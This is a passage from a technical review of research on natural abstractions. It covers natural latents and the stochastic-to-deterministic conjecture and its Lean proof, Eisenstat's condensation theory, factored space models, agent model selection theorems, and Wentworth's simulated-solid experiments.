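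A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. By the theorem, every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundant variable. It is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observations, each latent determines the other, so the two can differ only in how they represent the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. If the conditions hold only approximately, each latent has low entropy given the other.

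The Telephone Theorem left open whether two observers of the same finite system would arrive at the same summary. This result shows that they will if both summaries are natural latents.

### When Alice has her guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell's second theorem is that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" part follows directly because Bob's latent is a mediator, and every mediator determines a natural latent.

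For the "only if" part, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. Given X₁, nothing about X₁ is uncertain, so it is independent of X₂ and Bob's choice is allowed. Alice's guarantee must cover this choice, so X₁ must determine her latent. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition. Alice's latent mediates by assumption, so it is natural.

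Readers of the paper noted that this last assumption is essential. Without the requirement that her latent mediate, Alice could get her guarantee by using a constant, which is a function of anything Bob might use but tells her nothing.

The "only if" step also shows that the theorem requires little of Bob. If he stores every pixel of one photograph and has no concept of a bicycle, his latent still determines the bicycle's colour. The theorem establishes that Bob has the information, but he may not keep it as a separate variable, and it may be impractically hard to extract. The scrambled message that Jenner, Lang and Chan described would satisfy the theorem but remain unreadable.

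For this reason the paper doesn't prove the 2021 claim that many kinds of mind will converge on the same abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell say convergence was not their main focus, but they offer an informal argument for it. A system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to use the smallest mediator. A system that has to cope with losing individual inputs should tend to track redundant information, all of which a natural latent contains. The argument is plausible for brains and trained networks, which face such pressures, but it depends on what those systems are like, and no theorem yet supports it.

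### Two thousand coin flips

The paper works through a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records only whether heads or tails was more common. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is a redundant variable to a good approximation, because the second batch nearly always has the same median. The exceptions occur when the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips measure the bias to within about 0.03, so in a range about 0.06 wide, the second batch leaves about one bit of uncertainty about the first median. That suggests an average error of around 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

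According to the theorem, the bias must determine the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and a more careful version of the proof lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is reasonably tight here.

The median is not a natural latent, however. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information about each other, and the median accounts for less than one bit. The bias accounts for all 3.9 but isn't perfectly redundant. Adding the second batch to the first doubles the data and narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of √2, which adds about half a bit of information about it, however long the batches are. Wentworth and Lorell use the bias of a die as a standard example of an approximate natural latent. It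 is one in the sense that this half-bit error is small compared with the information shared, but the error does not shrink towards zero as the number of rolls grows.

### When no natural latent exists

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. In the exact case, redundancy requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, the same kind of deterministic constraint as in the Telephone Theorem. Mediation then requires the observations to be independent given that shared value.

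The combinations of X₁ and X₂ form a table, with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂. An exact natural latent exists if the possible combinations can be sorted into blocks so that no two blocks share a row or a column and the observations are independent within each block. The latent is the label of the block. If the whole table is a single block, the observations are independent and the latent is a constant.

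Two fair bits that disagree 10 percent of the time do not fit this description, because all four combinations are possible and the bits are not independent. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, 2026) gives formulas for the errors of the two simplest candidates. A constant has a mediation error of I(X₁; X₂), which is 0.53 bits here. A copy of the first bit has a redundancy error of H(X₁ | X₂), which is 0.47 bits. The two bits share about half a bit of information, but no function of them isolates it with a total error below 0.47 bits.

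With more complex observations, the two simple candidates can both be poor even when an exact natural latent exists. One reader of Harwood and Gillen's post gave an example with two strings of 2k random bits, where the first k bits always match and the rest are independent. The k matching bits are an exact natural latent. A constant fails the mediation condition by k bits, and a copy of one whole string fails the redundancy condition by k bits.

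Wentworth and Lorell also apply the idea to Markov chains, where it handles the problem of finite windows fairly well. An example is the earlier chain, in which one bit never changes and the other takes a fresh random value with probability 1/500 at each step. The observations are the starting state and the state some number of steps later. The two candidate latents are the whole starting state and the permanent bit alone.

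| Steps between observations | Redundancy error of the whole starting state | Mediation error of the permanent bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 100 | 0.44 bits | 0.56 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |

Unlike the limit in the Telephone Theorem, a natural latent depends on the timescale someone cares about. Over 10 steps, both bits belong in the summary, and over 1,000 steps, only the permanent one does. At 100 steps, neither summary works well. Natural latents should therefore be common in systems whose features either last or vanish quickly, and scarce where information fades gradually.

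### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell made several attempts before reaching the version in the 2025 paper. Their original redundancy condition was weaker, requiring only that the remaining observations give almost as much information about the latent after any one is removed. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* replaced this with the condition that any single observation gives about as much information about the latent as all of them together. The two conditions are the same when there are only two observations.

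A larger change concerned randomness. The early definitions allowed a latent to remain uncertain even after someone had seen all the observations, as long as the second observation added almost no information about it beyond what the first gave. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a stochastic natural latent. A reader suggested the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples at about the same temperatures. Temperature explains why the two go together, and someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but can't tell the exact temperature from either.

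In July 2024, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced the stricter version, in which each observation almost fixes the latent's value. In the mirror example, such a latent would have two values, "a temperature at which the mirror fogs" and "a temperature at which it doesn't".

The stricter version gives a much better guarantee. If Alice's latent is stochastic, Bob's latent contains all the information about it that the observations do, but may not determine its value. Wentworth and Lorell used stochastic latents in an earlier version of their paper, from March 2025, which they later called "mediocre", mainly because this caveat applied to everything in it. They had kept the stochastic version because it was more general. Many latents in scientific and everyday models aren't exactly determined by the data, so a theorem that excluded them might have applied to very little.

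They conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable error also exists. This is easy to prove in the exact case, because any exact natural latent is a block label, perhaps with some irrelevant noise attached, and discarding the noise leaves a deterministic latent.

The approximate case is harder, and a reader's example in the comments on *$500 Bounty Problem* helps show why. Someone draws one of 32 coins, each with a five-bit label that encodes its bias, and flips it in two batches of 200. The flips reveal the first bit of the label with reasonable confidence and the last bit hardly at all. Deleting bits from the end therefore makes the label more redundant, but also a worse mediator, because the two batches still share information about the deleted bits. A proof along these lines would have to show that there is always a good place to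 stop deleting bits.

### A failed proof and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell offered the $500 bounty in April 2025 for a proof of the conjecture, and spent most of the next four months working on it themselves. In August they published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, closed the bounty, and said they expected the result to underlie nearly all their future work on natural latents. They then rewrote their paper for deterministic latents.

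Harwood and Gillen had been about to try for the bounty, but decided to study the published proof instead, hoping to improve its bound. After about 20 hours, they found a fatal flaw in the proof.

The flaw was in a supporting result that Wentworth and Lorell had published as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Suppose someone discards a redundant latent and draws a replacement using only one of the observations. The replacement should be nearly as redundant as the original, and Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that its error was at most nine times the original's. Their argument first shrank all the errors by replacing the latent with a blank most of the time, then used an approximation for small errors. That approximation works only if the two probabilities in each comparison have a ratio close to one, and the shrinking step leaves most of the ratios unchanged.

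Harwood and Gillen found a distribution in which the error grew more than tenfold, and examples in which it grew without limit soon followed. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests but had attributed them to rounding errors. They now thought it more than 80 percent likely that this was a fatal flaw "for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

The theorems about Alice and Bob still hold, since their proofs don't use resampling. But Wentworth and Lorell lost their reason to believe that deterministic latents were general enough to matter. Lorell soon proved a version of the resampling result using a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but it was unclear whether to adopt that measure in the rest of the theory.

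By January 2026, Harwood and Gillen had strong numerical evidence for the conjecture itself. For pairs of binary variables, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one, and a search over variables with three values found no higher ratio. They could not find a general proof, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might succeed within a year or two.

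Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell (2026) announced a proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. He had produced it in about a month with large language models. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that for any pair of finite observations and any stochastic latent over them, there is a deterministic latent with at most 1,771 times the total error. Contributors working with AI systems soon cut the constant to 698 and then to 96. Others showed that the constant can't be below about 1.95, and extended the result to any number of observations, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

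The conjecture is therefore true, but the proven factor of 96 is too large to be much help in small systems. For two yes-or-no observations, either a constant or a copy always has a total error of half a bit or less, so the theorem adds nothing unless the stochastic latent has an error below about 0.005 bits. In Carol's example, the bias has an error of about half a bit on each redundancy condition, for a total of one bit. The theorem therefore guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits, but a constant already achieves 3.9 bits. The guarantee would be useful if the true factor is close to 2, as Lorell expects.

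A stronger form of the conjecture, that there is always a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and has a comparable redundancy error, is false. In the comments on Lorell's post, the AI model Claude Opus 5 gave a counterexample based on two fair bits that sometimes disagree. The stochastic latent reveals the first bit with some small probability and is otherwise blank, so it mediates slightly better than a constant and adds only a tiny redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't mix two options like this, so if it mediates better than a constant, it has the full redundancy error rather than a small fraction of it.

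The proof seems important to the wider research program because the 2025 paper depends on deterministic latents being general enough. One of the people who extended the proof disagreed, calling it a fun challenge but doubting that it was particularly important to the program. The proof gives little insight into why the theorem is true. Lorell describes it as unfit for human readers and hopes that a tighter bound will come with a proof people can understand.

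### Categories and components

Natural latents can describe categories as well as single systems. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs, because one can learn these properties from almost any dog, and each dog's other properties are specific to that dog.

This assumes that someone has already decided which things are dogs. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) is about how two agents could agree on the grouping itself. In its example, a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", the bartender points to a picture on the menu to confirm, and the customer gets what they expected. The customer and the bartender are both Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that consider every computer program that might have generated their data and give more weight to shorter ones.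 The post restates the natural latent conditions in terms of program lengths instead of probabilities, and uses them to pick out particular clusters of objects. This suggests that the idea doesn't depend on one mathematical framework, although no real system can carry out Solomonoff induction.

Wentworth and Lorell have also made some progress on dividing a summary into parts, one of the gaps that Jenner, Lang and Chan identified. The state of an electronic circuit is a single large summary, but an engineer describes it as separate wires and transistors. Wentworth and Lorell look for components of the summary that are themselves natural latents over different physical pieces of the circuit. They claim only that this works "to some extent".

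### How restrictive the assumptions are

The theorems allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but they require Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about the observations. To see why close agreement isn't enough, suppose a channel is meant to transmit a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that it works and Bob is almost certain that it outputs pure noise, but each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. By the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, yet Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message and Bob's is a constant.

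This rules out any guarantee in which the mismatch between latents is proportional to the disagreement in predictions. The limitation is less damaging for agents with plenty of shared experience, since a single message through the channel would show who was right. But it matters for alignment, as one reader pointed out, because with a more tolerant theorem, a superintelligence only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world would still need something close to human latents for that part. Wentworth and Lorell replied that the Solomonoff version does tolerate approximate agreement, and that there are probably other ways around the problem. They have not proved the general result the reader wanted.

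The agents must also divide the world into the same observations, and the result can depend heavily on the division. In the earlier example of the drawer, the kind of coin is a poor natural latent over two single flips but an excellent one over two batches of twenty. Grouping observations like this usually improves the bounds. Wentworth and Lorell note that applying their theorems to 1,000 separate rolls of a die gives a poor bound, because the error grows with the number of observations, and that two batches of 500 are likely to give a much better one. The theorem needs redundancy over only two observations, so Alice can choose a convenient pair. But Bob has to recognise the same pair, and the paper assumes that he does without explaining why. The earlier objection that redundancy depends on the choice of variables therefore still applies.

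Requiring Bob's latent to mediate is reasonable if Λᴮ stands for his whole model of how the observations are related. A model that left much of the relationship unexplained would be a bad one, and any small remainder only adds to the error bound. The guarantee then applies to all his latents taken together, so Alice learns that her concept is somewhere in Bob's model, but not that any one of his concepts matches it.

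Finally, the redundancy condition excludes many things people care about. In principle, humans could use an AI system's latents to work out a redundant variable without seeing the observations. But as another reader noted, people often care about facts that ordinary sensor data don't come close to determining. Sincere happiness may be an example. No short recording settles whether someone is sincerely happy, so that fact is not redundant over short recordings.

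### What remains to be worked out

In the 2025 update, Wentworth and Lorell list four problems that natural latents leave open in the part of the theory about the physical world.

- *Representation.* The theorems identify which information different agents will share, but not the form it takes. Any reversible recoding of a natural latent is equally natural, so the theory has no preference between a gear's speed written as a number and the same number in an elaborate code.
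- *High-level laws.* Natural latents might show that voltage and current are the right variables for a circuit. They say little about why voltage equals current times resistance, how to derive such a law efficiently from the underlying physics, or what form laws of this kind take in general.
- *Sampling the details.* A natural latent summarises what matters at a distance, but someone may also need a realistic example of the low-level state, such as an arrangement of molecules in one small region of a gas. To generate one, they would first need a realistic state for the region's boundary, and Wentworth and Lorell do not know how to produce that either.
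- *Diagrams.* Circuit diagrams, dependency graphs and nearly every other technical drawing consist of parts joined by lines, which mathematicians call string diagrams. Wentworth and Lorell want to know why this format is so common, and whether one can prove that it is able to express every natural abstraction.

The last question may have an answer less favourable to the hypothesis. One reader of the update suggested that people draw such diagrams because they can't keep track of many interactions at once. Methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C because of many small molecular effects, and no textbook has a diagram of them because nobody could follow it. Textbooks instead describe the simulation program that produces the number, since its structure is simple enough to draw. If this is right, the popularity of these diagrams reflects the limits of human memory more than the structure of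 the world, and an AI with a larger memory might have little use for them.

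## Related mathematics by other researchers

Wentworth and Lorell proved their central theorem, that a mediator determines every redundant variable, using diagrams that show which variables depend on which. One reader later found a shorter proof as an exercise, using only the standard rules of information theory. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, such a proof needs three steps.

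1. Anyone who knows X₁ has at most ε_red bits of uncertainty left about Λ′. So H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + ε_red.
2. Learning X₂ along with Λ′ can only reveal more about X₁. So I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂).
3. Mediation limits the first of these terms to ε_med. The second is at most ε_red, because X₂ alone leaves no more uncertainty than that about Λ′.

The total is ε_med + 2ε_red, the same bound as before. The steps also work almost unchanged with the lengths of computer programs in place of entropies, which may reassure anyone who doubts that two agents' private latents have a joint probability distribution. The proof builds directly on Wentworth and Lorell's work and adds no new guarantee, but the same reasoning helps in understanding a more ambitious theory.

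Sam Eisenstat, who has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the theory of condensation in 2025. It deals with a system of summaries, some broad and some narrow, whereas a natural latent is a single summary of what some observations share.

### Notebooks at an information desk

Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) introduces the theory by contrasting it with compression. In classical information theory, the goal is the shortest encoding of all the data, which usually has to be decompressed before anyone can look anything up. Condensation instead measures how much one has to read to answer particular questions.

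Demski gives the example of an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, it helps to put the equations in a separate notebook tagged with both subjects. Otherwise, the clerk has to fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both.

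In the mathematical version, the questions correspond to given variables X₁, …, Xₙ, and the notebooks correspond to latent variables. There is one latent Y_A for each non-empty set A of given variables, though many of these latents may be constants that hold no information. The set A is the latent's scope and corresponds to a notebook's tags. Each given variable must be a function of the latents whose scopes include it, so the latents together determine all the given variables.

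To answer a question about a set B of given variables, one reads every latent whose scope overlaps B. Eisenstat's conditioned score for that question is

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all Y_C with C strictly larger than and containing A),

where the sum runs over every A that overlaps B. The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a narrow notebook always fetches the broader ones that cover it too. The fluid mechanics notebook can therefore assume that its reader has the one on differential equations.

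The score can't be lower than H(X_B), the entropy of the answers, because the latents are enough to reconstruct the answers. If the score equals H(X_B) for every B, the condensation is perfect.

### Three words and a topic

*Elementary condensation* (Jan Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen independently from two options, *cat* or *dog* for animals and *hammer* or *saw* for tools. This makes four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The table shows how many bits one has to read under several ways of storing them.

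| Storage | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Everything in one block | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic with scope {2, 3} | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic with scope {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The single block is ideal for someone who wants all the data but wasteful otherwise. Storing the words separately repeats the topic each time. If the topic's scope leaves out word 1, that word needs its own copy of the topic, and questions that span the two copies take an extra bit. Only the last arrangement is perfect, and it is also how a person would naturally describe the data.

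### Why good condensations agree

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must correspond. The proof resembles the argument about mediators and redundant variables. In a perfect condensation, any one of the variables in a latent's scope determines the latent's value. Latents with different scopes are also independent, conditional on the latents that cover both scopes.

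Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation, and consider the latents whose scopes include both X₁ and X₂. Alice's latents mediate between X₁ and X₂. Bob's latents are redundant over X₁ and X₂, since either variable alone determines those latents. Alice's latents therefore determine Bob's, and by the same argument Bob's determine hers. The argument extends to larger scopes by adding one variable at a time.

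The match is between collections of latents, each containing all the latents at a given scope or broader, so individual latents may differ. In the example, Alice might store only "first or second option" for word 1, while Bob stores the word itself. Both choices score perfectly, because the word contains just one more bit once the topic is known. Alice needs both the topic and her extra bit to work out what Bob has stored.

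Eisenstat's main result, the objectivity theorem, extends this to imperfect condensations. Information may then leak from one scope into neighbouring ones, so the theorem compares one person's latents with a somewhat larger collection of the other's. The bound on the remaining uncertainty grows if the latents are hard to work out from the given variables or are not quite independent in the required way. Like the natural latent theorems, it applies to finite systems, and its error bounds are in bits.

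### Compared with natural latents

To see what condensation adds, suppose four words share a topic. One coin flip decides whether the first two are in English or French, and a separate flip decides the language of the last two. A perfect condensation stores the topic with scope {1, 2, 3, 4}, the language of the first two words with scope {1, 2}, and the language of the last two with scope {3, 4}.

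No exact natural latent exists over all four words. The topic alone doesn't mediate, because the first two words still share a language. Adding both languages fixes this, but word 1 reveals nothing about the language of words 3 and 4, so the combined latent isn't redundant. Smaller groups do have natural latents: the topic and first language for words 1 and 2, and the topic alone for words 1 and 3. Condensation puts these results into one model and specifies which words each piece belongs to. This partly supplies the separate units of abstraction that Jenner, Lang and Chan found missing in 2023.

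One can convert a natural latent into a condensation by giving the latent the broadest scope and storing each observation separately below it. The conversion roughly doubles the error. In the exact case, the agreement between natural latents is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

In the other direction, one can gather all the latents that contribute to more than one variable. This collection mediates between the variables, and anyone who knows all but one of them can nearly determine it. In the four-word example, it consists of the topic and both languages, which any three words reveal. The collection is a weak natural latent, similar to Wentworth and Lorell's original version. The stronger kind, in which a single observation is enough, requires almost no narrower structure among the variables.

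Natural latents still have the advantage of being local. Someone can show that temperature is a natural latent between two chunks of gas without modelling anything else, including the noise in each chunk. A condensation has to account for every detail of every given variable. It also has many more quantities to check, since a condensation of 20 variables has a score for each of 1,048,575 possible questions, while a natural latent has one mediation error and 20 redundancy errors.

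The two theories have similar aims, and Shallow Review lists them under the same agenda, but Eisenstat's formalism is separate from natural latents. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world, and he would prefer a theory of what agents can have in common without that assumption. Demski points out that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't yet reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which there is essentially one correct set of latents.

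### When the data will not condense

Some data have no good condensation. One example is two fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, so only a constant latent can be worked out from each of two variables alone. The only remaining option is to store each variable separately, which takes three bits for a question about all three, even though their joint entropy is only two bits because any two determine the third. Demski notes that relationships like this mean even an approximately perfect condensation is not always possible. Natural latents over all three variables also fail here.

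A more common problem is that one observation may reveal a latent only vaguely, as a single flip does with a coin's bias. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, proposes a looser standard, almost perfect condensation, in which someone may need more than some fixed number of the relevant observations to work out a latent. In his example, there are many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum from rolling two of them. A single sum reveals little about either die, but with enough suitably varied sums, good models should agree on the biases of the individual dice as latents.

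To match latents one to one, Eisenstat also needs their scopes to be well separated. How different the scopes must be depends on the number of observations needed to infer a latent. For example, suppose one latent describes a tree's overall shape in a picture and another describes one of its branches. If the branch covers much of the tree, a viewer has to see part of the branch to judge the overall shape, so the theory can't cleanly separate the information in the two latents. This problem goes away only when the tree is much larger than the branch.

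Without good separation, a weaker form of agreement may still be possible. One of Eisenstat's test cases is a random walk, a path that moves one step up or down at random at each moment. One person might summarise the path by its position at certain times, first near the middle, then within each half, and so on. Another might choose slightly different times. Eisenstat expects each position in one summary to be nearly determined by a few positions in the other, even though no two match exactly. He would like to know whether the same holds for the different coarse-grained descriptions that physicists use for magnets near a critical temperature. Many people's concepts may be related in this looser way. Translation would then still be possible, but an AI system need not have a single internal variable for *tree*.

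Almost perfect condensation was also somewhat disconnected from the original score, and Eisenstat wanted to close that gap. Later work has partly closed it by showing that a low conditioned score implies that latents are easy to reconstruct and have the right independence properties, though a low score does not limit the number of latents. The converse requires a stronger reconstruction condition.

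Demski has more general reservations about condensation as a model of thought. The score ignores how much computation a clerk has to do after fetching the notebooks, so it does not penalize an encoding that contains the right information in an unreadable form. The results also depend on the assumption that visitors ask several questions at once, which is hard to justify independently. If the clerk answered each visitor's questions as a single combined request and storage did not count toward the score, the best-scoring method would be to store a separate compressed answer for every request, with no shared concepts. He suggests that the score should also count storage.

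A version of condensation that uses program lengths has a further problem with coin flips. Demski (2026) explains in *Condensation and relevance* that recording one flip takes a whole binary digit however biased the coin is, so a latent for the bias saves no space. Grouping several flips together solves this. An alphabet in which common symbols take up less than a full digit would also solve it, but he hasn't fully worked out that option.

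### First scores on language models

Eisenstat's paper gives no algorithm for finding a good condensation. Kirchner used the score to compare existing methods for extracting features from language models. He recorded a model's internal activations on 50,000 short texts and broke them down in several ways. These included a sparse autoencoder, which learns many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. He used random directions as a control.

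He turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable and defined its scope as the word positions it correlated with. In artificial data with seven known shared concepts, the sparse autoencoder closed 86 percent of the gap between the score for storing the raw data and the best possible score. It also came out ahead on the openings of children's stories, by a smaller margin. One of its features for the stories responded to the phrase "once upon a time there was a", which provides information about many positions at once.

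The ranking of the methods changed on a task in which the model had to recognise a repeated word from a pool of 50. Principal component analysis did best because its features divided the pool into large groups. The autoencoder's top features each picked out a single word, so a handful of them carried little information about which word had appeared. The score therefore seems to measure how well a method's assumptions fit the concepts in the data. On random passages of web text, every method was within about 0.1 bits of storing the words separately. Kirchner's explanation is that nothing is consistently shared between word positions in such passages.

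These tests show that the score can distinguish between methods, but they don't test the objectivity theorem. Testing the theorem would require training at least two systems, finding representations that score well in each, and checking that the same concepts appear at the same scopes. Kirchner proposed to do this with two autoencoders trained from different random starting points. Even a positive result would be limited evidence of convergence, because both autoencoders would be applied to the same language model.

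### Putting a gas and its temperature in one model

In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) study how to represent a detailed description and a summary of it together. Researchers usually describe causes with a graph of arrows between variables, where the pattern of arrows shows which variables are independent. These graphs work poorly when some variables exactly determine another, as the energies of a gas's particles determine its temperature.

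Let X be a list of measurements, Y their average, and Z a noisy reading of Y. Once Y is known, X adds no information about Z. Y also adds none once X is known, because X determines Y. The paper shows that no graph can correctly represent both facts and also show that Z depends on X and Y.

In a factored space model, every variable is a function of independent background factors, such as separate coin flips. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors needed to determine it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap. For example, let X be the first of two coin flips and let M record whether the two match. If both coins are fair, X and M are statistically independent. But X's history is the first flip and M's is both flips, so they are not structurally independent. A bias in the second coin would make them correlated. The main theorem is that two variables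 are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of probabilities for the background factors. A more complicated definition of history extends this to conditional independence.

The theory of factored space models reframes finite factored sets, so it originated separately from Wentworth's work, although some of the same people worked on both. Eisenstat is one of the authors, as is Leon Lang, who formalised the Telephone Theorem. The theory provides a language in which microscopic variables and their summaries have equal status, and the authors are interested in applying it to neural networks. But it doesn't predict which summaries a mind will use. The same observations can have many factored space models, including a trivial one with a single factor, and the framework by itself gives no reason to expect two agents to choose the same one.

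### What competent agents must contain

The 2021 roadmap also called for selection theorems, which would show what a system shaped by training or evolution must contain. In the most relevant recent result, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that an agent competent at a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment.

The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70 percent of the time. One can offer the agent a choice between two goals for the next 100 presses, either that the door opens more than k times or that it opens at most k times. A perfect agent will choose the first goal for every k up to 69 and the second from 70 onwards. The switching point reveals the probability that the door opens. One can reconstruct how the whole environment behaves by offering similar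 choices for every action in every situation. The estimate is less accurate if the agent makes some mistakes, and longer goals make it more precise. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need such a model.

Aran Nayebi extended the result in 2026 to agents that do well on average over a range of tasks, and to agents that see only part of their environment. The latter need some memory of what they can't currently observe.

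These theorems link performance to what a learner must know, which the early work on abstraction did not do. But they recover a model in terms of states and actions that the researcher has already defined. They don't show that the agent groups those states into concepts such as trees or temperature, or that another competent agent would group them the same way. Recovering a model from an agent's behaviour also doesn't show where the information is stored inside a network. The roadmap's theorems about modularity and about which abstractions a system learns would be different results.

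### A shared question and a small readership

Wentworth and Lorell wrote one of the eight outputs that Shallow Review lists under natural abstractions. The others include condensation, factored space models and studies of similarities between trained networks. This suggests considerable interest in how different minds might come to share concepts, but only some of that work depends on Wentworth and Lorell's answer. For instance, the theorems about competent agents don't use natural latents.

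A much smaller group of researchers does use natural latents. They have found errors, shortened proofs, improved bounds and worked out the relationship with condensation, mostly in posts on the forums where Wentworth and Lorell publish. This scrutiny is useful, and is more than the early theorems received in their first year. But few people outside this community have tested whether the theory helps with problems they already had.

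Condensation has a similar readership so far. In *Condensation*, an exposition published in November, Harwood (2026) calls Eisenstat's paper "pretty hard-going" and reports that several others found it difficult too. This first instalment covers the motivation, definitions and scoring functions, and leaves the theorems about perfect condensation to a sequel.

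## The program's own experiments

The theorems show what two minds would have in common if the world contained summaries of the right kind, and experiments are needed to test whether it does. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth wrote that the hypothesis was ultimately an empirical claim and that researchers still lacked the tools to test it. He set aside six months to build them.

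### A simulated solid

The first experiment came almost at once, in April 2021, and Wentworth described it in *Computing Natural Abstractions*. He built an artificial world of 50,000 variables spread over a plane, each connected to its neighbours. Each variable was a weighted sum of the variables feeding into it, plus normally distributed noise. The system can be pictured as a solid object whose small pieces push elastically on one another while heat jostles them. In such a system, ordinary matrix arithmetic is enough to compute exactly what one region reveals about another, which nobody can do for most systems.

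He picked two distant regions, with 109 and 129 variables, and calculated the covariance between every variable in one and every variable in the other. A singular value decomposition splits this table of covariances into separate channels. Each channel links a weighted combination of variables in the first region to one in the second, and its singular value is the strength of that link. The number of channels with nonzero strength is the number of quantities needed to summarise all the information in the first region about the second.

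The four largest strengths were about 600,000, 122, 0.19 and 0.001. Wentworth trusted the arithmetic down to about a hundred-millionth of the largest value, which leaves three channels. The most generous count was seven. He then repeated the calculation with a third region in place of the second and again found about three. The two strongest combinations in the first region were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. So nearly the same small summary of the first region worked for both of the other regions, as the hypothesis predicts.

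Wentworth also checked a less interesting explanation, that the summary was just a list of the variables on the region's edge, which always screen off its interior. But when he enlarged the region, the number of edge variables grew and the size of the summary stayed flat. In networks with no geography, where any two variables are only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers, and those from the two vantage points matched only some of the time. He had set the strength of the connections at a tipping point. With weaker connections, noise wipes out all information at a distance, and with stronger ones, a single combination of variables dominates the whole system. He expected a world that abstracts well at the tipping point to do so on either side of it.

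This is the program's clearest positive result, and the account is detailed enough for others to repeat the work. But Wentworth built the test world from the ingredients he expects to produce abstractions, local connections and noise, without any chaos. One reader also pointed out that living things and machines hold some quantities steady by adjusting many others, which a random network is unlikely to do. The experiment bears on only one of the three claims of 2021. The three numbers have no everyday names, so they can't show that the summaries match human concepts, and the experiment included no learner, so it couldn't test convergence.

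### Chaos and the six-month report

Wentworth planned to extend the method by treating more complicated systems as approximately linear within small regions. He hoped experiments on those systems would guide the theory, which he considered the fast way to make progress. In his September 2021 six-month report on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he wrote that this plan had run "straight into a brick wall".

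The obstacle was chaos. In Wentworth's theory, an abstraction is whatever information chaos doesn't destroy, so a method for finding abstractions has to work out what chaos destroys. Someone looking at a small region of a system's possible states can measure how quickly nearby trajectories separate. But a chaotic trajectory also keeps returning close to where it started, usually after a long detour outside that region, and whether the system is chaotic depends on the detour. No linear approximation inside the region can reveal the detour, so Wentworth concluded that the whole approach was a nonstarter.

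He went back to what he called "glacially slow theorizing", which produced the Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. He had derived the key condition for the Telephone Theorem early on but abandoned it because he thought it applied only to deterministic systems. He recognised its importance two and a half months later.

At the end of the six months, he had not run any of the three originally planned types of experiment on a realistic simulation. His next milestone, which he felt "very close" to, was a program that could take in a low-level simulation of a system and output the system's natural abstractions. One reader approved of the report because it kept the community informed, but advised most people to wait for the final report, whether its results were positive or negative.

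### The Game of Life and handwritten digits

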